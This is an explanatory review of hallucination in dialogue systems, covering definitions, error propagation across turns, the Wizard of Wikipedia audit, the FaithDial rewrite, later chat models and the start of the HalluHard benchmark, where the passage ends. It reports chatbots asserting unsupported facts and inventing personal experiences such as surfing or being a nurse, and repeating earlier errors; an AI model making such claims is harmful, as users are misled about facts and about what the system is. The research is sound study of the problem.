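# Hallucination in dialogue systems: how unsupported claims arise in conversation and how they are revised

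## What an unsupported claim is in a conversation, and what it means to revise one

A dialogue system is a computer program that converses with people in ordinary language. Current systems run on large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text to predict how a piece of writing continues. The model composes a reply by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. The reply reads fluently whether or not anything supports it. A language model hallucinates when it makes an unsupported claim, which is one that neither the relevant source nor the conversation backs. Such a claim may still be true. The source can be a document, a database, a web page or the record of what a software tool did.

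"Hallucination" originally had a more positive meaning. In computer vision it referred to filling in plausible detail, for instance when sharpening a blurred image, as Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022) note in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*. Researchers on machine translation and summarisation later used the word to name a fault, and they mostly studied single outputs, such as one summary of one document. In dialogue, a faulty sentence remains part of the conversation as it continues.

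### The transcript as input

A language model keeps no memory of a conversation from one reply to the next. OpenAI's *Conversation state*, a guide for software developers, describes each request to a model as independent and stateless. Each contribution by one speaker is a turn, and all the earlier turns together form the transcript. To continue a conversation, the developer sends the transcript again with each new message from the user. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* describes the same arrangement for the Claude models. Both companies can also store the transcript on their servers so that the developer doesn't have to resend it. The earlier turns are still input to the model, and OpenAI bills for them each time.

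When a model generates its tenth reply, its input normally includes its previous nine replies and everything the user wrote. If one of those nine replies contains a false claim, the claim is part of that input, and nothing in the format marks it as doubtful. In very long conversations, developers cut or summarise the early turns because a model can process only a limited amount of text at once.

### True, supported, consistent

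Suppose a tourist office in Scotland runs a chatbot and gives it a short passage to base its answers on, which researchers call knowledge-grounded dialogue. According to the passage, the Forth Bridge is a railway bridge across the Firth of Forth and opened in March 1890. A visitor writes, "Hello! I'm taking my daughter to see the Forth Bridge on Saturday. What should I tell her about it?" The chatbot replies, "Hello! I think it's the handsomest bridge in Scotland. It carries trains across the Firth of Forth, and it opened in 1910. John Fowler and Benjamin Baker designed it." The visitor asks, "1910! So was it still new when the First World War began?" and the chatbot answers, "Yes, it was only about four years old."

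A claim can be true in the world, supported by the passage, or consistent with the transcript, and it can meet one of these conditions but not another.

| Claim about the bridge | True in the world | Supported by the passage | Consistent with the transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| It carries trains across the Firth of Forth | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| It opened in 1910 | No | No, the passage has 1890 | Yes |
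| Fowler and Baker designed it | Yes | No, the passage is silent | Yes |
| It was about four years old when the war began | No | No | Yes |
| It was 24 years old when the war began | Yes | Yes, given the date of the war | No |

The system never gave the answer in the last row. It is the right answer, and it clashes with what the visitor has just read.

A good deal of the confusion about the word hallucination comes from researchers using different criteria, with some checking whether a claim is true and others whether a source supports it. Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, include both in their definition, which covers text that is "factually inaccurate or unsupported by external evidence". Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, give an example where the two criteria conflict. A model reads that Sherlock Holmes lives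 at 221B Baker Street but, when asked where Holmes lives, answers that he is a fictional character with no real address. A researcher on summarisation might call that a hallucination because it contradicts the text, while a researcher on general question answering might not. Similarly, in *The Map of Misbelief* (2025), the given text gives 2001 as the year Google was founded, so an answer of 1998 is correct but unfaithful to the text.

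As a remedy, Liu and colleagues propose that every test specify what counts as the truth, how much of it is available to the model, and which source takes precedence when two conflict. The last item matters most in the tourist office example. The visitor is the authority on their own plans, so the transcript is good evidence that there is a daughter and a trip on Saturday. But it is not evidence of when the bridge opened, because only the system has given a date. Without a rule about precedence, the false date in the second turn would count as support for the false age in the fourth.

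The most common classification divides hallucinations into intrinsic ones, which contradict the source, and extrinsic ones, which cannot be verified from it. Ji and colleagues apply this distinction to dialogue by counting both the transcript and any external knowledge the system has as the source. In one of their examples, a database lists the Pickwick hotel as moderately priced. A reply that puts the hotel in a high price range is an intrinsic hallucination, while one that puts it in San Diego is extrinsic, because the entry gives no city and the hotel may well be there. By the same test, the 1910 date is intrinsic, and the sentence about Fowler and Baker is extrinsic but true.

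Ji and colleagues also class a system's contradiction of its own earlier turns, which older work called inconsistency, as intrinsic. Read literally, that makes the correct answer of 24 years an intrinsic hallucination, because it contradicts the wrong date the system gave earlier. *K-FinHallu* (2026), a benchmark of Korean conversations about finance, uses slightly different definitions. A reply can contradict either the transcript or the retrieved passages, but only the passages can verify outside facts. That is a sensible way to treat a system's own past statements, but it doesn't help the visitor who gets the right age after the wrong date.

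These terms are widely used, but not consistently. *The Map of Misbelief* uses "extrinsic" only for information without a basis in the model's training data. Liu and colleagues judge each claim true, false or unknown by a chosen standard, and a reply counts as a hallucination only if at least one claim is false. If the passage were the only standard, they would accept the sentence about the designers, while Ji and colleagues would flag it. Ji and colleagues' stricter definition suits a system whose operator has told it to rely on a source, because the user cannot tell which additions happen to be true.

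### What a single question and answer lacks

The sentence "It opened in 1910" makes no definite claim until the reader knows what "it" refers to. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a conversation about George Harrison's first solo album, in which the user asks how old he was when it came out and the system replies "he was 25 years old". Their method first rewrites the reply so that it stands alone, as "George Harrison was 25 when *Wonderwall Music* came out". The rewrite needs the album as well as the name because Harrison was 25 for only a year. The next step is to test attribution, the property of a claim that a named source supports it, by asking whether an ordinary reader would accept the sentence with "According to" and the source put in front. When Rashkin and colleagues had people apply this test,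 they hid the source until the annotators had decided whether they understood the reply, because readers who can see the source tend to fill in gaps that the conversation leaves open. To understand the chatbot's last reply, a reader has to take the bridge from the first turn, the date from the second and the war from the third.

Some sentences in a conversation need no evidence, such as a greeting or the opinion that a bridge is handsome. In *Detecting Response Generation Not Requiring Factual Judgment*, Kamei, Shiono and colleagues (2024) sorted sentences from dialogue into four types: agreement and feedback, suggestions and advice, personal opinions and experiences, and objective information. They would fact-check only the objective information, because they worry that a system becomes dull to talk to if it drops everything its source does not support. Ji and colleagues likewise tolerate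 more unsupported content in conversation than in summaries, because a dialogue system also has to hold the user's interest.

The exemption is hard to apply. In *DialFact*, Gupta, Wu and colleagues (2021) asked workers whether replies contained anything they could verify in Wikipedia. Agreement was only 0.49 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, partly because of sentences like one calling Guns N' Roses the greatest rock band of all time. Questions can also contain claims. One of Gupta and colleagues' examples of a refuted claim is "Isn't it somewhere in north Pacific?", a reply about Ireland. The exemption seems weakest for personal experience. Kamei and colleagues' annotators exempted a sentence about how the speaker's low back pain usually improves within a few weeks. People would normally take another person's word for this, but from a chatbot the sentence is false, because a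 chatbot has no back, and a user might take it for medical advice.

A program can check a reply to "When did the Forth Bridge open?" against the one right answer, but "What should I tell her about it?" has hundreds of right answers. *DialFact* gives an example in which a speaker mentions family in Ireland and asks whether the other has ever been there. It lists four natural replies: one contains no claim to check, one is right about where Ireland is, one is wrong, and one makes a claim about tourism that the evidence cannot settle. Because there is no single model answer, a checker must assess each claim separately, and whoever revises the reply has no single target text.

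The question that follows the visitor's "1910!" assumes the date is correct, and a system that simply answers it is treating its own mistake as information from the user. *MM-Snowball* (2026) builds test conversations about images on this pattern. Once a false statement about the picture is in the transcript, later questions refer to the non-existent thing as "it" or "they", and the models tend to go along with the conversation even though the picture contradicts it.

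Error propagation is the return of an earlier false claim, or of claims built on it, and it happens even when no one is trying to cause it. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 write 729 replies in 150 real conversations between people and chatbots. A judge model, which is a language model that scores another model's output, flagged harmful carry-over from earlier replies in 104 of the 729, about 14%. In 27 of those, a false claim reappeared as if it were true. In one of the paper's examples, a smaller model listed *The Bell Jar* and *The Handmaid's Tale* among novels with child narrators, though neither has one. The user next supplied an essay that mentioned neither book and asked for an abstract, and the model included both books in it.

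Such counts depend on the judge, although Huang and colleagues checked some of the flagged cases by hand. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) has more direct evidence of cause. In its experiments, the more errors were planted in the earlier turns of a long task, the lower the accuracy at the hundredth turn. Larger models were no less prone to this, at least among those that answer without a separate reasoning stage.

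### The steps of a revision

Revising a reply means finding the claim, looking for evidence, deciding whether the evidence supports the claim, and editing the reply. *Factcheck-Bench* (Wang, Gangi Reddy and colleagues, 2023) divides this work into eight smaller steps, which show where it can go wrong.

Finding unsupported claims in a reply takes three steps. The first splits the reply into atomic claims, the smallest statements that can be checked separately, rewrites each so that it makes sense alone, and sets aside any that need no check. For example, "It carries trains across the Firth of Forth, and it opened in 1910" becomes two claims, each with "the Forth Bridge" in place of "it". The second step searches for evidence and classifies each passage found as supporting the claim, supporting part of it, refuting it or having no bearing on it. The third step labels the claim as true, false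 or lacking enough evidence. The edit can then replace a detail, delete a detail or delete the whole claim, and a last step puts the sentences back in their original order and removes repetition.

Wang and colleagues had ten annotators do this for 94 replies, which contained 661 claims worth checking. An automatic search found enough evidence to settle 439 of them. The annotators had to search for evidence themselves for the other 222, a third of the total. A reply of 50 to 150 words took 15 to 30 minutes, even with software built for the job.

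An editor who changes only 1910 to 1890 is revising the claim in place. Wang and colleagues want an edited claim to keep the intent and style of the original, a quality that other researchers call preservation and measure in various ways. This is easy with the date but harder with the sentence about Fowler and Baker, because an editor who has only the tourist office's passage must either delete something true and useful or keep something the passage does not support.

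*Factcheck-Bench* covers single replies to single questions, so its procedure ends once the reply is correct and reads well. In a conversation, the new version also needs coherence, which is how well a turn fits the turns around it. If we put 1890 into the second turn, the visitor's "1910!" no longer responds to anything, and "about four years old" remains in the fourth turn.

### A draft, a sent message and the stored transcript

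How much that matters depends on which text the revision changes. It can change a draft the user has not seen, a message the system has already sent, or the stored transcript the model will read before its next reply.

An unsupported claim is easiest to fix while the reply is still a draft. If a check catches 1910 before the reply goes out, the visitor reads 1890, the transcript records 1890, and later replies don't build on the wrong date. However, checking delays every reply. If the check catches nothing until the fourth turn, the repair is harder, even though that reply is also still a draft. The check can change "about four years old" to "24 years old", but 24 looks like an arithmetic mistake to someone who has just read 1910. The draft now also needs a sentence withdrawing the earlier date.

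Once the message is sent, the visitor has read the date and may have passed it on to the daughter. Editing the message does not undo that, so the honest repair is a correction in a new turn. The correction informs the user, but the false date stays in the transcript, with the retraction some way below it. A language model may process that transcript differently from one without the error.

In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave models reasoning problems together with a wrong solution and compared their accuracy with their accuracy on the problems alone. Across 11 models and eight sets of tasks, performance typically fell by 10 to 20% when the wrong solution was included. Accuracy still fell on most of the tasks when the researchers labelled the solution as wrong and warned against copying it. On a puzzle whose answer is an arithmetic expression equal to 24, the new attempts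 were also closer in structure to the wrong solution than attempts made from scratch.

These numbers may not apply directly to dialogue. The strongest models' scores fell much less. On one set of competition problems, a single wrong solution without the label lowered the score of GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model, from 52% to 18%, but GPT-5's only from 89% to 88%. The warning prevented a large drop on only one benchmark, MMLU, which tests knowledge more than reasoning. A retracted date is more like a wrong answer on MMLU than a failed proof, so a plain correction may work better in conversation than Cheng and colleagues' main results suggest.

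Editing the stored transcript removes the error. Anthropic tells developers that earlier turns under Claude's name need not have come from Claude, so a developer can change 1910 to 1890 before the next request. Huang and colleagues tested a much cruder edit on the 96 flagged replies in the three most common categories. They replaced every earlier chatbot reply with unrelated text of the same length and had GPT-5.2 answer again. The judge model found the original problem in none of the new answers, which suggests that the content of the earlier replies caused the problems, not the length of the transcript. This edit is useless as a repair because it also removes correct information. One of the new answers included an apology for the "unrelated garbage text" in the earlier replies, as if GPT-5.2 had written it. Replacing each earlier reply with a one-sentence summary worked better, and the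 answers were often judged better than those based on the full transcript, but the error remains if the summary includes "opened in 1910".

Editing only the transcript also fails to inform the visitor, who remembers 1910 and whose own message still contains it. A model that reads 1890 in its own earlier turn and then "1910!" from the user may well politely correct the visitor for the system's mistake.

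## Wizard of Wikipedia, a set of conversations that people audited and then rewrote

In 2022 a team of researchers corrected more than 5,000 conversations from Wizard of Wikipedia, a dataset for training chatbots. They measured how often a correction left the user's next message replying to something no longer in the conversation, like the visitor's "1910!" after a change to 1890, and they rewrote those messages too. Both speakers in the dataset are people, so it also shows how unsupported claims get into a system's training data before the system exists.

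### How people wrote the conversations

*Wizard of Wikipedia* (Dinan, Roller and colleagues, 2018) paired online workers to talk about one of 1,365 topics, such as commuting, bowling or Gouda cheese. One of them, the "wizard", could consult Wikipedia. The other, whom later researchers call the "seeker", could not, and was meant to be curious. Before each of the wizard's turns, a search program showed the opening paragraphs of articles that matched the last two turns, along with the first ten sentences of the article on the original topic. The wizard clicked on the one sentence most relevant to the reply they had in mind, or on an option to use none, and then wrote the reply. The dataset has 22,311 conversations and 201,999 turns.

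Dinan and colleagues wanted a model to take over the wizard's part, so Wizard of Wikipedia is a dataset for knowledge-grounded dialogue. They asked the people playing wizards to imagine that they had just met someone curious, and to present what they read in a fun and engaging way instead of parroting it. Dinan and colleagues noticed that both speakers mixed facts with personal feelings, and they did not treat this as a fault.

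### The 2022 audit

In *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models*, Dziri, Milton and colleagues (2022) asked whether chatbots hallucinate because of how they work or because of the conversations they learn from. They checked only replies for which the wizard had selected a sentence, comparing each with the selected text alone, which averages 27 words.

Their labels build on an earlier benchmark called BEGIN. In *Evaluating Attribution in Dialogue Systems*, Dziri, Rashkin and colleagues (2021) had people label 12,000 chatbot replies as fully attributable, not attributable or generic. "Generic" covers greetings and remarks like "I don't know about that", and is separate because a good measure should not penalise ordinary small talk as heavily as a misleading claim. In a pilot they also tried to divide the unattributable replies into those that go beyond the source, those that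 contradict it and those that are off topic, but they gave this up because the boundaries were too hard to define and annotate. The first two categories roughly correspond to extrinsic and intrinsic hallucination, so that distinction is evidently hard to apply.

The audit uses five labels. These examples all come from human wizards.

| Label | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | The source supports the whole reply | The wizard describes dragons as legendary creatures in the myths of many cultures, as the source does |
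| Hallucination | The source does not support the reply | In a conversation about time travel, the wizard names a Harry Potter story as a favourite |
| Partial hallucination | The source supports only part of the reply | The wizard agrees with the seeker about romantic gestures, then adds a description of love from the source |
| Generic | The reply conveys no facts | The wizard asks whether the seeker is a fan of hard rock |
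| Uncooperative | The source supports the reply, but it does not fit the conversation | The seeker can't find a job and asks what the wizard does, and the wizard defines marketing |

A second set of labels records what a reply does in the conversation. Dziri and colleagues took these from a scheme for coding speech that William Stiles published in 1992. Disclosure reveals the speaker's opinions, feelings or experiences, and edification gives objective information. The other four labels are advisement, confirmation, question and acknowledgement.

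Two linguistics students labelled 200 randomly chosen wizard replies. Their agreement was 0.89 for the first set of labels and 0.78 for the speech acts, where 1 is perfect agreement. Four online workers, who had passed a test and a trial round, then labelled another 4,000. To measure agreement among non-experts, three workers each labelled the same 500 replies. Their agreement was 0.75 for the first set and 0.61 for the speech acts, which is high for judgements about conversation.

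The linguists found hallucination in 62% of the wizard replies, with 19.7% fully hallucinated and 42.3% partly. Only 24.1% were both faithful to the source and cooperative. The workers found a higher rate of hallucination, 74.4%. A random sample of 200 has a margin of error of about seven percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference. The workers probably judged the replies more strictly than the linguists did.

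Neither figure measures the share of statements that were false. The wizards had many more paragraphs on their screens than the annotators checked, so if a wizard selected one sentence and added a fact from the next paragraph, that fact counts as unsupported.

The narrow source can't be the whole explanation, though, because hallucination was no less common in two other datasets with much longer sources. CMU-DoG, a set of conversations about films, has about 215 words of source text per reply, and TopicalChat, which covers many subjects, averages about 300. The linguists found hallucination in 66.5% of the CMU-DoG replies and 63.9% of the TopicalChat replies. Full hallucination was also much more common than in Wizard of Wikipedia, at 61.4% in CMU-DoG and 46.8% in TopicalChat. People who have to read a longer text before replying may use less of it.

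Disclosure accounted for most of the hallucination in all three datasets: 50.9% in Wizard of Wikipedia, 56.2% in CMU-DoG and 61.5% in TopicalChat. The wizards were following Dinan and colleagues' instructions to make conversation.

### Models trained on the conversations

A model that learns from these conversations could be expected to hallucinate about as often as the people in them. To find out, Dziri and colleagues trained three models on each dataset, and the same two linguists labelled a sample of 200 replies to test items. One was GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019 whose wrong names Dziri had studied earlier in work on a system called Neural Path Hunter. The second, DoHA, processes the source and the conversation separately. The third, CTRL, is a version of GPT-2 that its designers built to stay close to the source. These are the results for Wizard of Wikipedia, leaving out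 generic replies:

| Who wrote the replies | Fully hallucinated | Partly hallucinated | Faithful and cooperative | Faithful but uncooperative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human wizards | 19.7% | 42.3% | 24.1% | 8.5% |
| GPT-2 | 66.0% | 15.2% | 11.7% | 3.6% |
| DoHA | 39.6% | 28.9% | 12.7% | 7.1% |
| CTRL | 31.0% | 5.0% | 19.5% | 42.0% |

GPT-2 hallucinated in 81.2% of its replies, compared with 62% for the people whose conversations it was trained on. Dziri and colleagues call this increase amplification. People usually combined an addition of their own with something from the source, whereas two-thirds of GPT-2's replies contained nothing the source supports. For example, when a user asked what it thought of cinematography, GPT-2 replied that it was studying the subject in school and had practised photography for over 15 years.

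The rise for GPT-2 was also about 15 points on each of the other two datasets, so that result looks solid. The evidence on DoHA is weaker. Its rate on Wizard of Wikipedia was 68.5%, six or seven points above the human rate, and with samples of this size that difference could be due to chance. Its increase was clearly larger only on TopicalChat.

Dziri and colleagues infer that hallucination is easier to learn than faithfulness. That seems plausible, since "I love that too" fits almost any message, while a faithful reply has to use one particular source sentence. They also list four possible causes, which they did not test. The first is that a model continues from words a person wrote during training but from its own words in use, so an early mistake in a reply can lead to more. The second is that standard training rewards a model for assigning high probability to every reply in the dataset,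 including the bad ones. The third is choosing each word partly at random, which sometimes passes over the word the source supports. The fourth is what the model learned earlier from internet text.

CTRL adds markers called control tokens to the model's input. During training, the tokens indicate whether a reply is objective in tone, how many words it shares with the source and whether the source entails it. To generate a reply, the operator sets the tokens to the desired values. The method reduced hallucination to 36.0%, well below the human rate.

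However, 42.0% of CTRL's replies were faithful but uncooperative. Most of these copied long stretches of the source, or all of it, without adapting them to the conversation. When asked the question about cinematography, CTRL answered "You're right", recited the source's dictionary-style definition almost word for word, and asked "What about you?" The linguists marked that reply as faithful, but few people would probably enjoy the conversation. Only 19.5% of CTRL's replies were both faithful and cooperative, a smaller share than for the human wizards. On the other two datasets, its hallucination rates were 67.0% and 65.2%, no lower than the human rates. A score for hallucination alone would rank CTRL far ahead of the human wizards on Wizard of Wikipedia, which is a good reason not to evaluate dialogue by that score alone.

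### Opinions and personal stories

About half of what the audit counts as hallucination is disclosure, such as a speaker saying they love science fiction. Such a statement isn't made up, and Dziri and colleagues themselves call disclosure natural in conversation. Kamei and colleagues exempt opinions and experiences from fact-checking, so they would accept most of these replies.

Even if disclosure were excused and made up half of the 62%, roughly three wizard replies in ten would still contain something else that the source does not support. But the main answer to the objection is that the dataset exists to train a machine. A chatbot that learns from a wizard to write about loving to surf has never surfed or had back pain. No Wikipedia article could show that such a sentence is false, because its truth depends on who the speaker is.

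This answer works better for experiences than for opinions. In *Robots-Dont-Cry*, Gros, Li and Yu (2022) showed online workers short excerpts from nine sources of dialogue and asked them to imagine that the reply came from a machine, either a friendly humanoid robot or a chatbot from the year 2027. The workers rated whether the machine could truthfully give that reply. They judged that a machine could not truthfully say about 14% of the wizard turns from Wizard of Wikipedia, and the choice of robot or chatbot made little difference. That is less than half the share of disclosure that the audit implies, so people seem willing to accept much of it from a machine.

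The ratings are noisy. They cover only about 100 wizard turns, and Gros and colleagues found 80 of the 215 explanations for low ratings too unclear to classify. The most common clear reason, given in 25 explanations, was that machines can't have feelings or preferences, which is a philosophical position more than an observation. Still, if 14% of wizard turns are impossible and these are spread at random, about half of all conversations with four or five wizard turns would contain at least one.

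The audit's rule is too strict as a description of good conversation, but it is reasonable for choosing what a chatbot should imitate. An opinion about a film is a borderline case. If a chatbot says it has surfed, it is making a false statement about itself, and the user may ask about it next.

### FaithDial, the rewritten version

Because the problem lay partly in the data, Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues (2022) corrected the data in *FaithDial*. They considered deleting the bad turns, but that would either make a conversation incoherent or require discarding all of it, so they had workers rewrite the turns instead. They chose Wizard of Wikipedia over the other two datasets because fewer of its replies were impossible to fix and its sources are short. Ten trained workers edited 5,649 conversations, all opened by the seeker.

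They define a faithful reply in terms of logic. Let K be the set of statements in the source and u the reply. Then u is faithful if K has a non-empty subset Γ such that Γ ⊨ u, which means that u must be true if everything in Γ is true. A reply with no basis in the source is therefore unfaithful.

Workers had to replace whatever the source did not support with something it did support, in their own words and in a conversational tone. If the source did not contain the answer to the seeker's question, the wizard had to admit not knowing and offer something else from the source. Workers also had to add content to generic replies, make uncooperative ones fit the conversation, and write the wizard as a bot instead of a person.

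In one conversation, the seeker said they would love to learn to surf but were terrified of sharks, and asked whether the wizard surfed. The source describes surfing as a sport in which a person rides the forward or deep face of a moving wave. The original wizard replied, "I absolutely love to surf", called riding the forward face of a wave exhilarating, and asked whether there were many sharks nearby. The seeker did not know how many there were in the Gulf of Mexico, and asked where the wizard liked to surf. The wizard mentioned a hidden cove with great waves.

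All of this may be true when a human wizard says it, but if a chatbot said it, it would be error propagation, with the user's question prompting the second false claim.

In the rewritten version, the wizard says it can't surf because it is a virtual bot, sympathises about the sharks, and explains what a surfer does. This is much better, but it doesn't meet the formal definition, because a sentence about surfing doesn't imply that the speaker is a bot or is sorry about anything. The workers' instructions allowed both, which in practice restored some of the exemption for ordinary talk.

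The rewrite also changes much more than the unsupported claims. It drops the original question about sharks, which contained no unsupported claim and which the seeker answered with the remark about the Gulf of Mexico. If the worker had kept that question, the remark would still have made sense, and only the question about where the wizard surfs would have needed attention. The workers were trying to produce good training examples and did not aim to preserve the original text.

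The workers edited 21,447 wizard turns, or 84.7%. Three new workers then judged 500 of the edited replies, and the majority found 94.4% of them faithful. The editing workers had labeled 20.9% of the replies in the original conversations faithful. Different people judged the two versions, but a difference of more than 70 percentage points leaves little doubt that editing made the replies more faithful.

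Staying faithful to such a short source leaves some questions unanswered. Dziri and colleagues had a linguist go through 45 of the new conversations, and 48% of them contained something the wizard could not answer from the source. In those conversations, the wizard admitted not knowing in a third of its replies on average, then offered some other fact. Half of these admissions came in reply to factual questions about the topic, which a person with the whole article could perhaps have answered.

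### The seeker's next turn

The new wizard has never surfed, so the worker replaced the seeker's question about where it likes to surf. The seeker now confirms that sharks are the problem and asks whether there are waves anywhere other than in the ocean.

The worker who wrote that question could already see the source for the next turn, and the question fits it closely. The source, a sentence the original wizard had selected, says that surfers can also find suitable waves in lakes and rivers, so the new wizard can easily answer from it. Real users do not choose their questions to suit the system's source material.

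Workers had to edit 7,172 seeker turns, or 28.1%. Dziri and colleagues call this percentage low and take it as evidence that their method does not disrupt the conversations. That is fair for the finished dataset, since the workers fixed the seeker turns that no longer fit. But 28.1% is rather high as a measure of how often editing a wizard's reply disrupts the next turn, and it understates the effect because it includes the seeker turn that opens each conversation, which has no earlier reply to fit. Without those openings, about 36% of seeker turns needed an edit.

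The seeker turns that the workers left alone are also less natural than they look, because the seekers wrote them in response to the old replies, not the new ones. Someone who learns that they are talking to a bot might ask something different, even if their original words would still make sense.

In a live conversation, nobody can edit the user's next turn. If a system claims to surf and doesn't correct the claim before sending its reply, the user may ask where it likes to surf, and the system then has to admit that it doesn't surf and should not have said so. FaithDial has few if any examples of such admissions, because the workers removed the false claims that a wizard would have had to withdraw. A model can therefore learn from FaithDial how to avoid unsupported claims, but it can learn little about how to retract them.

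### What the models gained

Dziri and colleagues trained several models on the original conversations and on the rewritten ones, then had people rate 200 replies from each, with three raters per reply. Most of the comparisons use T5, a language model from Google. One version of T5 has control tokens like CTRL's. Another is trained contrastively, on one faithful reply alongside up to eight unfaithful ones. Each reply gets a score for how well it matches the source and the conversation. Training raises the faithful reply's share of the total score, using the negative logarithm of that share as the loss. Some of the unfaithful replies were the wizards' hallucinations. A model generated the others from sources in which the researchers had swapped verbs or names.

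The table also gives results from an automatic critic, a classifier that Dziri and colleagues trained on the original hallucinations and the corrected replies. The raters scored cooperativeness from 1 to 4.

| Model and training data | Hallucinated, by human raters | Hallucinated, by the critic | Cooperativeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5, original conversations | 55.8% | 46.5% | 2.97 |
| T5, FaithDial | 23.2% | 4.3% | 3.63 |
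| T5 with control tokens, original conversations | 44.2% | 45.2% | 1.97 |
| T5 with control tokens, FaithDial | 20.8% | 5.7% | 2.55 |
| T5 with contrastive training, FaithDial | 19.9% | 1.4% | 3.79 |

Replacing the data did more to reduce hallucination than adding control tokens to the old data. It cut T5's hallucination rate by more than half, with about a third as much training data, and the faithful replies also became more cooperative. Engagement ratings rose from 1.72 to 2.33. These ratings cover only replies that raters had already judged faithful, but they suggest that a chatbot can be both faithful and engaging. The version with control tokens was still the least cooperative of the models trained on FaithDial.

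The critic's hallucination rates are far too low. For plain T5 trained on FaithDial, it flagged 4.3% of replies, while people found hallucination in 23.2%. The critic had learned to tell the workers' corrected replies from the wizards' original ones, so it may partly have been recognising the workers' style, which T5 had learned to imitate. Dziri and colleagues had found a similar weakness in the measures they tested on BEGIN. Those measures tended to accept unsupported replies that reused words from the source and reject supported ones that paraphrased it.

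The contrastive model replied appropriately to 83.2% of the questions that the source could not answer, compared with 33.3% for a model trained on the original conversations. The two models were also trained with different methods, so the gap cannot be attributed to the data alone. When asked whether it had considered being a paramedic, the contrastive model replied that it was a bot and couldn't be one, then described the job, while the model trained on the original conversations replied that it was a nurse.

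Some of the benefit of training on FaithDial carried over to other datasets. On TopicalChat, people found hallucination in 71.4% of replies from a T5 model trained on that dataset and 41.0% from one trained on FaithDial. On CMU-DoG, the figures were 68.4% and 48.4%. Cooperativeness fell slightly on both, from 3.53 to 3.07 and from 3.43 to 3.29. Better training conversations greatly reduced hallucination in these models, but it remained common.

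### Chat models since 2022

All of these results come from small general language models that researchers fine-tuned, or trained further, on one dataset. Developers now usually build chat models through post-training, in which they train a much larger language model on many kinds of example conversation and on ratings of its replies by people or other models. They mostly don't publish this data, so outsiders can't audit it as Dziri and colleagues audited Wizard of Wikipedia, and the evidence has to come from how the finished models behave.

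In *Breaking the Trade-Off Between Faithfulness and Expressiveness for Large Language Models* (2025), Yang, Si and Lin gave FaithDial's sources and conversations to six small open chat models. When the models always chose the most probable next word, a judge model rated between 86.9% and 92.2% of their replies faithful. That would be a large improvement on 2022 if the judge's ratings are accurate. The same models averaged between 21.8 and 46.6 out of 100 on a second measure, the score from FaithDial's critic. Given the critic's record, neither figure is very reliable by itself.

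Comparisons within one measure are safer, and they support Dziri and colleagues' suggestion that choosing words partly at random is one cause of amplification. Doing so lowered the judge's faithfulness figure from 86.9% to 75.3% for Llama 2, a model from 2023, but only from 91.9% to 91.6% for Qwen 2.5 with 14 billion parameters, the largest of the six.

The conflict seen in CTRL between staying with the source and taking part in the conversation also appears in Llama 2. A method that favours words the source makes more likely raised Llama 2's faithfulness to 90.4%, but its replies fit the conversation less well and copied more from the source. Yang and colleagues' own method computes the probabilities for the next word with and without the source, then blends the two sets, giving the source more weight when they disagree. This raised faithfulness to 90.8% with no loss of fit to the conversation,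 so the conflict may be less fundamental than it appeared in CTRL.

Invented life stories seem to have become rarer. Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models*, tested four 2024 chat models in five-turn conversations with a simulated user. Some of the opening questions practically invited a false answer, such as what the model had most enjoyed doing as a child. The most frequent human-like behaviours were expressing warmth towards the user and using the word "I". Ibrahim and colleagues infer from the models' output that post-training suppresses references to a family or childhood while encouraging friendliness, but they did not examine the training. They also print a reply to a question about social anxiety containing the claim that the model has found deep breaths helpful and sometimes steps outside at parties,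 so this kind of claim had not disappeared.

A more recent test supports the same conclusion. In *Not What, But How*, Pawar, Masud and colleagues (2026) collected about 1.1 million replies from three open models to questions from Reddit. Human-like cues appeared in at most about 15% of any model's replies, and the variation was almost entirely in empathy, validation and emotion, not in personal history. But Pawar and colleagues excluded claims of physical experience, such as "I love to surf", because they thought nobody could verify them reliably from text. Each conversation also ended after one reply, so the test could not show whether one such claim leads to others. Ibrahim and colleagues found that after a model claimed to have a body, it was more likely to make similar claims in the next turn. The user's follow-up question may be part of the reason, as with the surfing wizard.

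Some researchers now train models to recognise gaps in their knowledge. In *FaithDial*, the wizard admits ignorance when the source lacks the information it needs, whereas *FAITH* (2026) deals with the limits of what the model has learned. In the *FAITH* experiments, describing a model's state of knowledge in words such as "known" guided answers better than giving a numerical uncertainty score. Many tests work against such training because they give no credit for "I don't know", which encourages guessing.

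Researchers have also changed how they make grounded conversations. In 2018, people wrote the Wizard of Wikipedia conversations freely, and nobody checked them until later. For *TalkFa* (2026), a collection in Farsi, OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote 4,184 six-turn conversations from Wikipedia paragraphs. Two native speakers then reviewed the conversations and checked every turn for unsupported information.

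FaithDial is still used as a test, but not always with its original standard. *Wiener Representation Filtering for VLM Hallucination Suppression* (2026) instructs its judge model to accept a claim if it appears in either the source or the earlier conversation, and to allow small talk without factual content. The instructions don't specify which of the two takes precedence, so a chatbot that has already claimed to love surfing can repeat the claim and count as faithful.

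## HalluHard, a test of whether errors grow over three turns

People wrote every turn of Wizard of Wikipedia and FaithDial before any model read them, so these datasets can't show whether a model's own errors accumulate. To find that out, researchers have to let the model hold a conversation and check each reply. Dongyang Fan and three colleagues did this with HalluHard, a benchmark released in February 2026 that asks three questions in a row. Older benchmarks had become too easy and mostly asked single questions, according to the project's website, *Hallucination Benchmark Leaderboard*. In law, research and medicine, the rate of unsupported claims rose in later turns, while in coding it fell.

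### How the test works

The benchmark has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on legal cases, academic research and medical guidelines, and 200 on coding. One medical question asks what role protein kinase inhibitors play in cancer treatment according to authoritative guidelines. A coding question asks for five software libraries for a particular networking task in the programming language Scala. These questions have many acceptable answers, as does the visitor's "What should I tell her about it?"

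A second language model plays the user. After each of the tested model's first two replies, it reads the conversation so far and writes a follow-up question, so each conversation has three questions and three replies. To save money, the researchers ran only 100 of the opening questions in each of law, research and medicine, but all 200 in coding.

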